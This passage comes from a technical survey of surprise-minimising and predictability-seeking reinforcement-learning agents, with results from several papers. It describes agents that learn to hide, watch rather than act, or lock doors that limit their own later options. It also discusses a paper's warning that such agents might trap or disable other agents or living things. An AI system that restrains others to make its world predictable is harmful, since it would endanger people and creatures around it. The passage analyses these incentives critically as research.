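Other methods make an agent predictable by charging it for the information it uses. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, trained agents that turn each state s into a compact summary z and choose actions from the summary alone. A second network predicts the next summary from the current summary and action. The agent's reward is

r_task + λ [log m(z′ | z, a) − log φ(z′ | s′)]

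where λ is the price per unit of information, m is the prediction, and φ is the probability of the summary once the agent has observed the new state s′. Suppose the observation gives a summary a probability of 1/2, and the prediction had given it 1/16. The agent pays for 3 bits. If the prediction had given it 1/4, the agent would pay for only 1 bit. When the prediction already matches what the observation provides, the new information is free.

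The agent can reduce its penalty by ignoring details that don't matter, by learning to predict better, or by going where prediction is easier. Unlike SMiRL, this method gives the agent no reason to stop a regularly flashing lamp.

Eysenbach and colleagues showed how limiting an agent's information affects its behavior in a driving simulation that rewarded fast progress without collisions. In one version, the agent could overtake by moving into the lane for oncoming traffic, and agents limited to less information overtook fewer cars. In another version, the agent had to stay in its lane. It used more information per observation when another car was within 15 meters, and a highly restricted agent learned to keep more than 30 meters away. The agent drove in a way that made the details of the traffic less important, but it didn't make the traffic itself calmer.

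The method also performed well when limited to very few bits per observation. On a walking task with a limit of 0.3 bits, it scored 3,562 points, compared with 1,978 for a method that used a network with memory and about 530 for simpler methods. Restricted agents coped better than unrestricted ones when the researchers hid observations, made the robot heavier or reduced friction.

Eysenbach and colleagues also proved that if an agent uses C nats of information per episode, following its predictions alone lowers its expected total reward by at most R_max √(C/2), where R_max is the highest total it could earn. With C = 0.02, the loss is at most a tenth of R_max. With C = 2 or more, the bound is uninformative because it is at least R_max. An agent that barely uses its observations therefore loses little without them, but it may already have given up reward to use so little information. Eysenbach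 and colleagues state that policies using few bits will often earn less on the tasks they were trained for, and they doubt that anyone can eliminate this loss.

This training deliberately links prediction and action. The predictor learns to forecast accurately, while the policy gets more reward for visiting states where the forecasts are accurate. The cautious driving therefore shows how a designer can build an agent that seeks out predictable states, but not whether a system scored only on its forecasts would learn to do so.

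Jarne Ornia and colleagues likewise let the designer weight their entropy-rate penalty against an ordinary task reward. A more recent method rewards predictable actions instead of predictable states. In *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, You, Wang and Liu (2025) trained a network to predict each action from the previous action and from summaries of the states before and after it. The agent gets a small bonus when the network assigns a high probability to the agent's action. A regular walking rhythm gets a larger bonus than erratic movement, but the bonus doesn't directly favor a world that stays the same.

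You and colleagues compared the method with robust predictable control and with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm without such a bonus. They trained each with 20 seeds on six simulated movement tasks. The table gives the average scores.

| Task | You and colleagues' method | Robust predictable control | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 Walk | 137 | 26 | 85 |
| Hopper Stand | 920 | 568 | 683 |
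| Walker Walk | 972 | 940 | 962 |
| Cheetah Run | 842 | 772 | 811 |
| Humanoid Walk | 479 | 53 | 317 |
| Quadruped Walk | 918 | 842 | 738 |

Robust predictable control scored below the standard algorithm on five of the six tasks, although the difference was clear only on H1 Walk and Humanoid Walk. This fits the drawback that Eysenbach and colleagues had described. The action bonus improved on the standard algorithm in every task, but only slightly in Walker Walk and Cheetah Run. It also made the agents more robust. With the robot's mass increased by half, agents trained with the bonus kept 80% of their original reward on average, compared with 73% for the standard algorithm.

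These gains came with very small weights on the bonus, between 0.00001 and 0.0001. The bonus also trains the network that summarizes the state, so some of the improvement may come from better summaries rather than from a preference for regular movement. In a separate test on Walker Walk, You and colleagues raised the weight from 0.0001 to 0.01, and the recorded movements compressed to about half their previous file size. They expect the method to hurt performance in tasks that require unpredictable behavior, such as poker, where regular betting patterns give away information to opponents.

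## Experiments where the agent sees only part of the world

In Tetris, a SMiRL agent sees the whole board, so it can make its observations more predictable only by making the board more predictable. An agent with a camera can do this more easily by turning the camera away from whatever is moving. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied agents with limited views in *Information is Power*. They designed Intrinsic Control via Information Capture (IC2), a method meant to make an agent look for moving objects and stop them instead of looking away.

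### Looking away

TwoRoom, one of the test worlds, is almost a literal version of the dark room objection. A wall separates an empty room from a busy one where particles move. The agent sees only the squares near it. It can move, do nothing, or tag a particle in view, which stops the particle permanently.

If the density model covers only what the agent observes, an agent in the empty room sees the same blank squares at every step, and its surprise soon falls close to zero while the particles keep moving next door. Tagging every particle would make its observations equally predictable, but the agent would first have to enter the busy room and watch the particles move, which is more surprising than hiding. If the agent could see the whole world, hiding wouldn't help, because the particles' positions would count toward its surprise wherever it stood.

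This gap also affects the theory behind surprise minimization. Friston and others argued in a 2010 free-energy paper that the entropy of an organism's sensations limits the entropy of the hidden states of its surroundings. Rhinehart and colleagues point out that the proof assumes a one-to-one match between states and sensations. That assumption fails for an agent in the empty room, whose view is the same wherever the particles are.

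Three objectives would lead an agent to behave differently in a field that contains trees, a goat and changing weather. An agent that minimizes the entropy of its next observation goes wherever the least is happening. An agent that minimizes belief entropy, its uncertainty about the present state of the world, looks for the goat to find out where it is, but has no reason to restrain a goat whose movements it can predict. An agent that minimizes the visitation entropy of its beliefs does best if those beliefs stay much the same throughout the episode, so it should find the goat and then build a fence around it.

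The paper's title refers to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that watches gas molecules and opens and closes a door to sort them. The sorted gas can do work that the unsorted gas couldn't, so the demon has turned information into power over its surroundings. Rhinehart and colleagues say they use this connection informally, and their results don't depend on it.

### Keeping track of what is out of sight

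The agent must remember objects it can't see to take their motion into account. IC2 uses a latent state-space model, a neural network that learns from camera images to summarize the state of the world. The summary has 16 variables with 16 possible values each. At every step, the model predicts how the summary will change after the agent's action, then corrects the prediction using the new image. The result is a belief, a probability for each possible state.

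When an object is out of view, the agent can't use the image to correct its prediction, so its uncertainty grows. For example, suppose a ball on a long row of squares moves one square left or right at random at each step. An agent that has just seen the ball has a belief entropy of zero. If it looks away, its belief entropy rises to 1 bit after one step, 1.5 bits after two and about 1.8 bits after three. If it stops the ball before looking away, the entropy stays at zero.

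The program also keeps a running average of the agent's beliefs during the episode, which has the same role as SMiRL's density model. This average can be spread out even if the agent is never uncertain, just as the flashing lamp had a visitation entropy of 1 bit although every flash was predictable.

### What each reward favors

Rhinehart and colleagues built five rewards from these parts. In the formulas below, q is the current belief, p is the model's prediction before it received the latest image, and q̄ is the average belief so far. E is the average over states, weighted by q.

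Two of the rewards use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra surprise from expecting one distribution when another is correct. IC2's reward is minus the divergence from q to q̄, so it is highest when the agent's current belief matches its average belief. The information gain reward is the divergence from q to p, which measures how much the latest image changed the agent's belief.

A small example shows which behavior the rewards favor. An object jumps at random to one of four places at every step, and the agent can hide from it, watch it or stop it. The table gives the reward per step in bits, assuming a perfect model and an episode long enough for the averages to settle.

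| Reward | Formula | Hide | Watch | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | E[log q] | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Niche creation | E[log q̄] | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Information gain | E[log q − log p] | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Niche creation plus information gain | E[log q̄ + log q − log p] | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| IC2 | E[log q̄ − log q] | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| SMiRL on observations | log-probability of the image | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The certainty reward penalizes ignorance, so it rules out hiding, but watching the object and stopping it score equally well. Information gain favors watching, because there is nothing more to learn from a stopped object. Niche creation, which applies SMiRL's reward to beliefs instead of observations, is the only reward in the table for which stopping the object is the single best choice. Adding information gain to it makes watching as good as stopping.

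The IC2 row is harder to reconcile with the method's purpose. Averaged over an episode, niche creation equals the negative of the visitation entropy of the agent's beliefs, the quantity Rhinehart and colleagues set out to minimize. IC2 adds the current belief entropy to niche creation, so it partly rewards uncertainty. They include this term to encourage exploration, hoping the agent will find a broader range of states in which it can remain. But an agent that stays equally ignorant throughout the episode has a belief that always matches its average, so it receives the highest possible reward. With a perfect model, IC2 would give the agent no more reason to leave the empty room than SMiRL on observations does.

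In the experiments, IC2 agents did leave it. One possible explanation is that the learned model is imperfect. It approximates each belief using five sampled guesses about the state, and guesses about a hidden moving object may shift from one step to the next. IC2 would penalize those shifts but not steady ignorance. If so, IC2's success depends partly on how the model approximates beliefs, and a better model could make IC2 less effective.

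### A second policy for exploring

None of these rewards can make an agent control something its model has never represented. If an agent trains its model only in the empty room, its beliefs don't include the particles. Those beliefs stay certain and constant, so the agent earns a high reward by doing nothing.

Rhinehart and colleagues therefore trained a separate policy to explore. Its reward is high where seven versions of the prediction network make different predictions about what happens next, which usually means that the model needs more data from that part of the world. In each round of training, the exploring policy and the control policy each played 20 episodes, and the model learned from both. The control policy learned only from its own episodes. It could benefit from a model trained on moving objects, but it still had to discover by trial and error that stopping them increased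 its reward.

This kind of exploration is about learning how the world works in general, while the information gain reward is for learning where things are at the moment. An agent can therefore keep earning that reward from a randomly moving object long after it has learned how such objects behave.

### Three worlds

The small version of TwoRoom is a five-by-five grid with two particles, and the agent sees a three-by-three area. The large version is a fifteen-by-fifteen grid with five particles, and the agent sees a five-by-five area. Episodes last 100 steps. The researchers recorded how many particles the agent had stopped, how many it could see, and the entropy of the particles' true positions.

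DefendTheCenter is another Doom scenario. The agent stands in the middle of a circular arena while monsters approach, and it can only turn left, turn right or shoot. Episodes last 500 steps. In OneRoomCapture3D, the agent moves around a large room with a bouncing box. It can capture the box by freezing it at close range or by standing next to it to pin it against a wall. Episodes last 150 steps.

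The comparison included an agent that chose actions at random and one rewarded for empowerment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) defines empowerment as the most information that an agent's actions can carry about the state that follows. In the middle of an open grid, four moves lead to four different squares, so empowerment is 2 bits. The comparison also included "oracles" to show roughly how well an agent could do. In TwoRoom and the 3D room, these were scripts that used the position of every object to find and freeze the nearest moving one. In Doom, the oracle was an agent trained on the game's own reward.

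Rhinehart and colleagues tested the policies after 5 million steps, using three random seeds and 50 runs per seed. Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of objects stopped, then the share in view. For the box, the figures are the share of time it was captured and the share of time it was in view.

| Agent | Small TwoRoom | Large TwoRoom | 3D room | Doom kills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% / 66% | 58% / 46% | 73% / 67% | 28.2 |
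| Niche creation plus information gain | 92% / 94% | 67% / 50% | 84% / 88% | 0.0 |
| Niche creation | 50% / 46% | 0% / 0% | 39% / 1% | 10.0 |
| Certainty | 6% / 1% | 0% / 0% | 29% / 16% | 7.2 |
| Information gain | 0% / 55% | 26% / 23% | 57% / 54% | 0.2 |
| SMiRL on observations | 25% / 27% | 11% / 9% | 46% / 20% | 7.6 |
| Empowerment | 0% / 46% | 0% / 0% | 49% / 22% | 16.2 |
| Random actions | 61% / 28% | 27% / 14% | 54% / 16% | 14.2 |
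| Oracle | 98% / 91% | 89% / 46% | 95% / 96% | 28.0 |

IC2 was the only intrinsic reward that beat random actions at controlling objects in every world. In the small TwoRoom it stopped nearly as many particles as the oracle, and in Doom it killed as many monsters as the agent trained to play the game. It did less well in the large TwoRoom, where most of the disorder remained. The entropy of the particles' true positions there was 3.13 for IC2, 3.40 for random actions and 1.02 for the oracle.

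The information gain agents watched instead. In the small TwoRoom, they kept 55% of the particles in view and stopped none of them. In Doom, they turned until a monster was close, then swung the view back and forth around it. A nearby monster moves in ways the model can't fully predict, so each image gives the agent new information, and shooting the monster would end that.

In the 3D room, IC2 agents tended to freeze the box. Agents rewarded for both niche creation and information gain tended to pin it against a wall without freezing it, so that it bounced between the wall and the agent at every step. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that the remaining movement provided extra information gain. In Doom, agents with this combined reward killed no monsters, so the information-gain half, which rewards watching, seems to have dominated completely. According to the paper's summary, agents with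 either reward found and shot monsters, but the figures support this only for IC2.

Like the agent that sheltered from the weather, an agent in the 3D room had to accept a lower reward before it could capture the box. In the researchers' plots of the opening steps of selected episodes, the niche creation and IC2 rewards fell as the agent moved in to pin the box and rose again once the box was trapped. Capturing the box increases the total reward only if the episode is long enough for the calm period afterward to make up for the initial drop.

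### How strong is the evidence of hiding?

Berseth and colleagues designed SMiRL for agents that know the state of their world, so its results in these experiments depend on how researchers adapt it. Rhinehart and colleagues applied it directly to the images the agent sees. They report that the agents tended to hide, and show one staying in the empty room of TwoRoom while the particles move freely.

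In the small TwoRoom, SMiRL agents stopped an average of 25% of the particles, while an agent taking random actions stopped 61%. The SMiRL agents had 27% of the particles in view, about the same as the random agent's 28%, and in the 3D room they saw the box a little more often than the random agent did. These averages are clear evidence that SMiRL agents didn't seek out or stop moving objects. They are weaker evidence that the agents actively avoided looking at them, since an agent that wanders at random also misses most of what is going on.

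Some of the agents that were supposed to keep track of unseen objects were more thorough in keeping those objects out of view. In the large TwoRoom, niche creation and certainty agents had 0% of the particles in view. In the 3D room, niche creation agents saw the box only 1% of the time. In Doom, niche creation agents tended to shoot the first monsters they saw and then alternate between turning left and right, which kept the camera on the part of the arena they had just cleared. The game had no action for doing nothing, so alternating turns was the closest they could get to standing still.

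These results conflict with the goat example, in which an agent looks for the goat to reduce its uncertainty. One likely reason is that the certainty reward measures the model's confidence, regardless of its accuracy. If the model becomes wrongly confident about objects the agent can't see, the agent can earn the reward without checking. Rhinehart and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by how well such models represent beliefs. Another likely reason is that the control policy never learned the benefit of stopping the particles, much as SMiRL failed to find the safe room in HauntedHouse without an exploration bonus. The two most successful rewards in TwoRoom and the 3D room both added a bonus to niche creation.

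Measuring surprise on beliefs therefore removes the incentive to hide only if the beliefs are accurate, and the agent still needs some help to find an alternative to hiding. With three seeds per method, the exact ranking of the rewards is uncertain, but the difference between stopping objects and watching them is large enough in the small TwoRoom and in Doom that more seeds probably wouldn't reverse it.

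The worlds also made control easy, because each had an action that stopped an object or killed a monster. The researchers chose or built these worlds partly because the agent could affect what moved. The results show that agents can learn to use such an action without a task reward, but not that they would invent a way to stop something if the designers hadn't supplied one.

### Trapping other agents

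Rhinehart and colleagues end their paper by warning that if several robots in the same place each had a niche-based reward, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others, because doing so would remove its uncertainty about them. Without safeguards, an agent placed among living things might learn to trap or destroy them, unless it estimated that cooperating with them would reduce its future uncertainty more.

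This is a conjecture drawn from the objective. The experiments included no second learning agent and no living things. The closest case is Doom, where IC2 agents killed about 28 monsters per episode without any reward for killing. But the agents could only turn and shoot, so the result is weak evidence of what an agent with gentler options would choose.

The conjecture is plausible because people, animals and other robots are often the least predictable things in a room. An agent trained to maintain a steady set of beliefs therefore has the most to gain from keeping them still. Behaving predictably wouldn't fully protect them, because under niche creation a robot that paces on a fixed schedule still adds to visitation entropy, as the flashing lamp did.

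The exception for cooperation protects others only while they are useful to the agent and hard to replace. Suppose another robot moves at random among four places, which adds 2 bits per step to the entropy that the agent minimizes under niche creation. While free, the robot also keeps three doors shut that would otherwise swing open and closed at random, adding 1 bit each. Trapping the robot would remove 2 bits but add 3, so the agent does better to leave it alone. If the agent learns to shut the doors itself, trapping the robot becomes worthwhile again.

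*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) reverses the surprise-minimizing reward by rewarding an agent for varied actions and for unpredictable changes in its world. The agent shared a grid with a pet that moved at random, and it could open or close a fence around the pet by pressing a lever. When both parts of the reward had equal weight, the agent left the fence open nearly all the time. When only varied actions were rewarded, the fence was open about half the time, because the agent had no preference about whether the pet was fenced in and used the lever to vary its actions.

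Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. That term is too strong, since the reward depended on how unpredictable the pet's position was, not on the pet's welfare. Reversing the sign of that part of the reward would favor a closed fence, because it makes the pet's position more predictable. This supports the logic of the warning, but they did not train an agent with the reversed reward.

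Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the warning since 2021. *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (Kaiser and Hamann, 2024) comes closest. It simulated 100 robots on a square grid whose edges wrapped around. Each robot sensed 14 nearby squares and could turn or move forward, but it couldn't enter an occupied square. One neural network chose its actions and another predicted its next sensor readings. An evolutionary algorithm selected pairs of networks over 100 generations, based only on the swarm's average prediction accuracy.

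The swarms settled into patterns that were easy to predict. On a 20-by-20 grid, about half of the evolved swarms formed mainly lines or pairs, in which the robots at the ends faced inwards and each robot had a neighbor blocking its way forward. In other patterns, the robots stayed in place by turning constantly. Kaiser and Hamann call the result a "boring" environment. When they removed 12 robots from one set of lines, the share of robots in lines fell to 69%, then recovered to about 80% as the remaining robots closed the gaps.

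Robots can immobilize each other when evolution selects for accurate prediction and the other robots are the main source of change. Selection did not separately reward calm behavior, but each action network evolved as a pair with a prediction network, so it could spread by making that network's predictions easier. Kaiser and Hamann caution that it is generally hard to tell whether the actions adapted to the predictions or the reverse. Chance and crowding also partly explain the patterns. On most grid sizes, the best of 5,000 randomly generated network pairs produced a similar mix of patterns, although lines and pairs of robots were more common after evolution.

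The swarm experiment doesn't test the warning, because no robot was worse off for being blocked. All 100 robots ran the same networks and shared one score, so a blocked robot's steadier readings raised the score for everyone. Even with separate scores, a robot rewarded only for low surprise might benefit from being trapped. The warning matters most for agents that have their own reasons to keep moving, such as delivery robots or animals. A direct test would put a surprise-minimizing agent among others with separate goals and let it restrain them or work with them.

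Recent work on groups of agents has mostly looked at rewards other than surprise minimization. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) studies agents that each maximize their own empowerment or another agent's, and notes that earlier empowerment research had mostly involved single agents. Belikov proposes three future experiments, one of which uses a network of agents that each have their own intrinsic reward.

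## Experiments in calm worlds, and rewards that mix seeking and avoiding surprise

Hugessen and colleagues tested SMiRL's reward by training the same agents in a calm world (a maze where only the agent moves) and an unstable one (an open grid where butterflies wander at random).

### Mazes and butterflies

One agent received SMiRL's reward, and another received the same reward with the sign reversed, so it earned more for states with low probability under its density model. Each world came in a 10-by-10 and a 32-by-32 version, with episodes of 100 to 500 steps. The researchers trained every agent for 10 million steps with five random seeds. They also had a task reward of one point for reaching the maze's exit or catching a butterfly, but they did not give it to these two agents.

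In the maze, the surprise-minimizing agent stood still, while the surprise-maximizing agent learned to find the exit. In the butterfly environment, the surprise-minimizing agent hunted butterflies, and the surprise-maximizing agent avoided catching them.

Both results follow from the density model, which keeps one probability per square for each kind of object, as in Tetris. Once the model has settled, a butterfly that wanders evenly over 20 squares adds about 4 nats of surprise per step, while a caught butterfly adds almost nothing. In the maze, the agent's own movement is the only source of surprise, so standing still earns the highest possible reward. Unlike HauntedHouse, the maze has no calmer place, so neither more training nor an exploration bonus would change the outcome.

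Furutanpey and Dustdar built their own versions of the two small grids and trained SMiRL with 15 seeds. The agent reached the exit only about 1% of the time on average, even over each run's best 20 consecutive episodes.

The butterfly result in Hugessen and colleagues' experiment is clearest on the large grid. On the small grid, even the random agent caught most of the butterflies, so catching them there required little skill.

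### Choosing a direction for each episode

Hugessen and colleagues' remedy is an agent that learns whether seeking or avoiding surprise suits its world. At the start of each episode, a bandit algorithm, which chooses repeatedly between options based on their past results, picks one of the two rewards. It gives a larger bonus to the option it has tried less often. After 100 episodes, a reward it has tried 10 times gets three times the bonus of one it has tried 90 times. The policy receives the bandit's choice as an input, so a single network learns both behaviors.

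The bandit needs a payoff that doesn't depend on a task score. Hugessen and colleagues use

f = |H − H_random| / H_random

where H is the entropy of the density model at the end of the episode and H_random is the same quantity for an agent that acts at random. The reasoning is that a random agent doesn't respond to what it observes, so an agent whose entropy ends up far from the random agent's must be controlling something.

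Suppose the random agent's entropy on a large butterfly grid is 10. An agent that catches butterflies has an entropy of 4, and one that avoids them has an entropy of 11. The payoffs are 0.6 for minimizing surprise and 0.1 for maximizing it, so the bandit settles on minimizing. On a crowded grid, the random agent catches most of the butterflies by accident, and its entropy may be only 4. An agent that also catches the rest has an entropy of 3, for a payoff of 0.25, while one that avoids them all has an entropy of 7, for a payoff of 0.75. The bandit now settles on maximizing, although the butterflies behave as before.

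In the experiments, the adaptive agent chose to maximize surprise in the maze and to minimize it in Tetris and on the large butterfly grid, where it caught more than half of the butterflies. On the small grid, and on large grids densely filled with butterflies, it chose to maximize surprise and avoided the butterflies. At intermediate densities, it switched between the two objectives.

The formula can also fail in the opposite way. In the imaginary 100-room maze that gave the relative entropy gap the wrong sign, random wandering covered 20 rooms evenly. Under the square-by-square model, its entropy is about 4.0 nats, compared with 5.6 for covering every room and zero for standing still. The bandit would receive 0.41 for exploring and 1 for standing still, so it would choose the dark room outcome. Entropy can't fall below zero in this model, so exploring is certain to be chosen only if it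 more than doubles the random agent's entropy. The bandit chose exploring in the researchers' own mazes, probably because a random walk makes little progress in narrow corridors.

Hugessen and colleagues also tested the adaptive agent on MinAtar, five simplified Atari games that they hadn't chosen for their entropy. In Breakout and Freeway, a game of crossing a busy road, it scored about as well as an agent trained on the game's own points. In Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, the agent trained on points ended with about the same entropy as the random agent. Playing those games well doesn't make the screen noticeably more or less varied, so rewarding an agent for seeking or avoiding surprise doesn't teach it to play them.

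In the full Atari version of Freeway, which the agents saw as screen images, the surprise-minimizing agent scored zero. The surprise-maximizing agent scored respectably, the adaptive agent slightly better, and the agent trained on points best. Freeway isn't a calm world, because the traffic keeps moving whatever the player does. But an agent can avoid being hit by never leaving the pavement, and it then scores no points.

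### Two policies in one body

Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, kept a surprise-minimizing policy but gave it an opponent. Two policies take turns controlling the same agent. The Control policy gets SMiRL's reward, computed on what the agent observes. The Explore policy gets the negative of whatever Control earns on its next turn, so it does best by leaving the agent somewhere that Control can't easily make predictable. Writing o_t for the observation at step t and p for the density model, the game is

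max over Explore, min over Control, of E[−Σ log p(o_t)]

where the sum runs over Control's turn. In practice, Fickinger and colleagues counted only the second half of that turn. If Control spends the first half crossing a noisy room to reach a switch, the crossing costs it nothing, and only what it observes afterwards counts.

They also proved a result about how much of the world the agent visits. Suppose each observation can come from only one underlying state, such as one room. The entropy of the observations then splits into two parts:

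H(observations) = average H(observation within a state) + H(states)

For example, suppose there are nine dark rooms, each of which always looks the same, and one noisy room that shows any of 1,000 pictures with equal probability. An agent that maximizes the entropy of its observations spends 1,000/1,009 of its time, or about 99%, in the noisy room. An agent that minimizes this entropy stays in one dark room. In the game, Control always takes the agent to a dark room, so the noise within rooms is zero wherever Explore has been. Explore can raise the total entropy only by varying which dark room Control ends up in, and it does best by spreading the visits evenly over all nine.

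The theorem assumes that the agent can reach a dark room from any state with certainty in exactly T steps, the length of Control's turn, and that it can make the return journey in T steps. Under these assumptions, if both policies play optimally, every state is within T steps of one the agent visits. This is a weaker guarantee than visiting every state, because a single visited room would satisfy it in a world small enough to cross in T steps. The theorem also applies only to optimal play, which two neural networks trained against each other may not reach.

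Fickinger and colleagues tested the method in grid worlds with four rooms, some dark and some with lights that changed color at random. The agent saw only a small window around itself. During training, the two-policy agent visited all the rooms, and it visited more rooms per episode than any other agent. SMiRL agents stayed in the dark rooms or turned to face a wall. This behavior is more direct evidence of hiding than the averages from the IC2 experiments.

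SMiRL agents weren't always passive, however. In a similar world with a switch that stopped the lights from changing, they pressed it about as often as the two-policy agent did. The novelty-seeking RND agent never learned to press it. When Fickinger and colleagues cleared the density model after every round instead of every episode, the two-policy agent pressed the switch more often than SMiRL did. The researchers suggest that clearing the model every round removes the benefit of returning to familiar places, so the agent gains more by calming the place it is in.

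In another experiment, a door separated a dark room from a noisy one where the agent started. Control acted for 32 steps, then Explore for 32, then Control for another 32. Control moved at random at first, then learned to find the door, whose position changed every episode, and go into the dark room. Explore learned to take the agent back to the noisy room and leave it as far from the door as possible, so that Control couldn't get out before its observations began to count. Control then learned to lock the door behind it during its first turn, making it harder for Explore to return to the noisy room.

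Since both policies share a body, Control was restricting what the same agent could do later. A SMiRL agent on its own would have no reason to lock the door, because it would stay in the dark room anyway. The behavior also conflicts with the purpose of the method. The proof assumes that the agent can get back from a dark room as quickly as it got in, and a lock that Explore couldn't undo in time would violate that assumption.

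The two-policy agent scored higher than the other methods in three of four Atari games and in a Doom scenario, with no training on the games' points. Fickinger and colleagues ran six seeds for each method but compared only the top three, so these scores show the method at its best. The caption to their Atari plots mentions five seeds, not six. In their tests, SMiRL did best in Freeway, where Hugessen and colleagues' surprise-minimizing agent scored zero. The two groups used different learning algorithms and image processing, which may explain the difference. Keeping only the best runs may also have excluded SMiRL agents that stayed on the pavement.

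### Half of each episode

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, removed the opponent and trained a single network to seek surprise in the first half of each episode and avoid it in the second. An extra input sets which behavior the network uses. The method measures surprise as the distance between a change of state and its nearest neighbors among other recorded changes, so it needs no density model.

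Zhao and colleagues trained three simulated robots for 2 million steps without a task, then gave each one 100,000 steps to learn a task such as walking or reaching. Across 12 tasks and 12 seeds, the average of the middle half of the scores was 6% higher with the mixed reward than with the same method's surprise-seeking reward alone. Most of the gain came from a four-legged robot, which scored 635 on walking with the mixture and 460 without it. The two policies from the adversarial method scored 353 and 337 on that task. A version that only avoided surprise did poorly with a two-legged robot. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, most of which require exploration in a world where little moves on its own.

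In Doom, where the movement comes from enemies, the mixed reward still beat the one that only avoided surprise, 510 to 462 in DefendTheLine and about 63,500 to 51,800 in TakeCover. The agents had by then also trained on the game's score, so these results measure how useful the earlier training was, not how the agents behaved without a task.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their schedule ignores the agent's situation. A robot that is falling over at the halfway point switches to avoiding surprise just as a robot in an empty room does. The researchers also tried a more complicated switching rule, which performed better but needed tuning and extra computation.

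### Rewarding only what can be learned

Furutanpey and Dustdar argue that an agent shouldn't have to switch between two rewards. Their method, PRIME, aims to reward surprise that more experience would remove and to penalize surprise that no experience can remove. The target is

expected surprise of the next state − (1 + λ) × the part that can't be learned away

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Take λ = 0.5, the value in their experiments. A door that always leads to the same one of four rooms, when the agent doesn't yet know which, has an expected surprise of 2 bits and no unlearnable part, so opening it is worth 2. Once the agent knows the answer, the door is worth 0. A television that jumps at random between four channels also has an expected surprise of 2 bits, but all of it is unlearnable, so watching is worth 2 − 3 = −1. A blank wall is worth 0. The agent therefore opens the door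 first, and only when it has nothing left to learn does it merely avoid the television. SMiRL's reward would favor the wall from the start.

The program can't compute this target exactly, so it estimates what is left to learn by counting how often the agent has taken each action in each position with each number of butterflies remaining. This part of the reward falls from 0.235 at a count of zero to 0.004 at a count of 99. The program withholds the noise penalty where the next four steps still offer something to learn. It also keeps the whole reward formula fixed for 1,000 steps at a time so the learning algorithm has a stable target.

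The table shows results on the two small grids, with 15 seeds and the same settings for both. Each butterfly episode began with six butterflies. The maze column gives the share of the agent's best 20 consecutive episodes in which it reached the exit.

| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Maze success at its best |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 2.29 | 0% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1% |
| Disagreement between predictive models | 1.72 | 100% |
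| Random network distillation | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Trained on the task score | 4.11 | 93% |

PRIME did well in both worlds, but so did random network distillation, which only seeks novelty. This doesn't fit well with the idea that agents need to avoid surprise in the butterfly world and seek it in mazes. SMiRL caught fewer butterflies than the novelty-seeking agent and only slightly more than the 2.45 caught by a policy that walked to the center of the grid and stayed there. Training lasted only 250,000 steps, compared with Hugessen and colleagues' 10 million, so SMiRL might have improved with more time.

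PRIME probably caught butterflies because it was seeking novelty rather than avoiding surprise. Its count includes the number of butterflies left, so each catch takes the agent to a less familiar state. Furutanpey and Dustdar describe the agent on this grid as a novelty-seeker and say that the falling number of butterflies supplied most of its reward for novelty. They left the butterflies' positions out of the count, reasoning that the agent could learn nothing from random movement. This is consistent with their theory, but it means that they, rather than the agent, decided which part of the world was noise.

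The experiments don't test the second half of the theory, in which an agent that has finished learning starts to avoid noise, because caught butterflies don't come back and the noise runs out during the episode. Furutanpey and Dustdar acknowledge that a proper test needs a world with persistent noise. They also leave a direct comparison with the adaptive agent and the mixture method to later work, and say that counting wouldn't scale to large or continuous worlds. Neither of their two ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method) removed the noise penalty, so its contribution to the scores is unknown.

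In the maze, PRIME's success rate fell to 4% by the end of training, while 14 of the 15 agents trained on the task score still reached the exit every time. The other agents trained without a task score also stopped reaching the exit. Furutanpey and Dustdar regard this as expected, since an agent that has explored the maze has nothing left to learn from it. They suggest saving the agent at its peak and then training it on a task.

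### Variety that teaches nothing

Rewards for seeking surprise have an opposite and equally basic failure. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* illustrates it with a machine whose alarm will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. The agent's first action is permanent. If it inspects the machine, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the machine's display then goes blank. If it plays instead, the display keeps showing random digits and colors when the agent presses buttons. The agent already knows the rule that produces them, so it learns nothing from them. It can hear the alarm either way.

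Inspecting gives the agent everything that playing would, because it could generate equivalent random digits itself. Playing never gives it the answer, since after any period of silence the alarm might still ring later. Yet several standard rewards favor playing:

- A bonus for observations that have occurred rarely favors it whenever the agent is scored over 64 steps or more.
- A reward for the surprise of each observation favors it however heavily the agent discounts later rewards.
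- Empowerment favors it because the buttons control the digits on the display.

In a separate three-state example, an agent that maximizes the entropy of the states it visits picks a random state that provides no information and stays there.

These are mathematical results about the policies that score highest under each reward, not outcomes of training, so the failure doesn't come from poor learning. A surprise-minimizing agent would do well in the alarm world, but only by luck, because it would inspect the machine to turn off the display. It would be just as willing to do so if the inspection revealed nothing.

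Rewarding what the agent learns about the world works better. For any fixed number of steps, a reward for information gain favors inspection in the alarm example. More generally, if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent starts by giving each some probability, a policy that acquires strictly better evidence always gains more total information. Small changes to the reward can undo this. Suppose an agent can learn four unknown bits at once or only three of them, one at a time. A reward for information gain favors the first option, by 4 bits to 3. But if the reward is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, learning all four at once earns 1.875, while learning three separately earns 1 per step, for a total of 3, so the agent would choose to learn only three.

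PRIME's target would favor inspection because inspecting both provides information and removes the noise. Its working version relies on a count, however, and whether that count rewards learning or mere variety depends on what the designer chooses to count.

### Do these methods answer the dark room objection?

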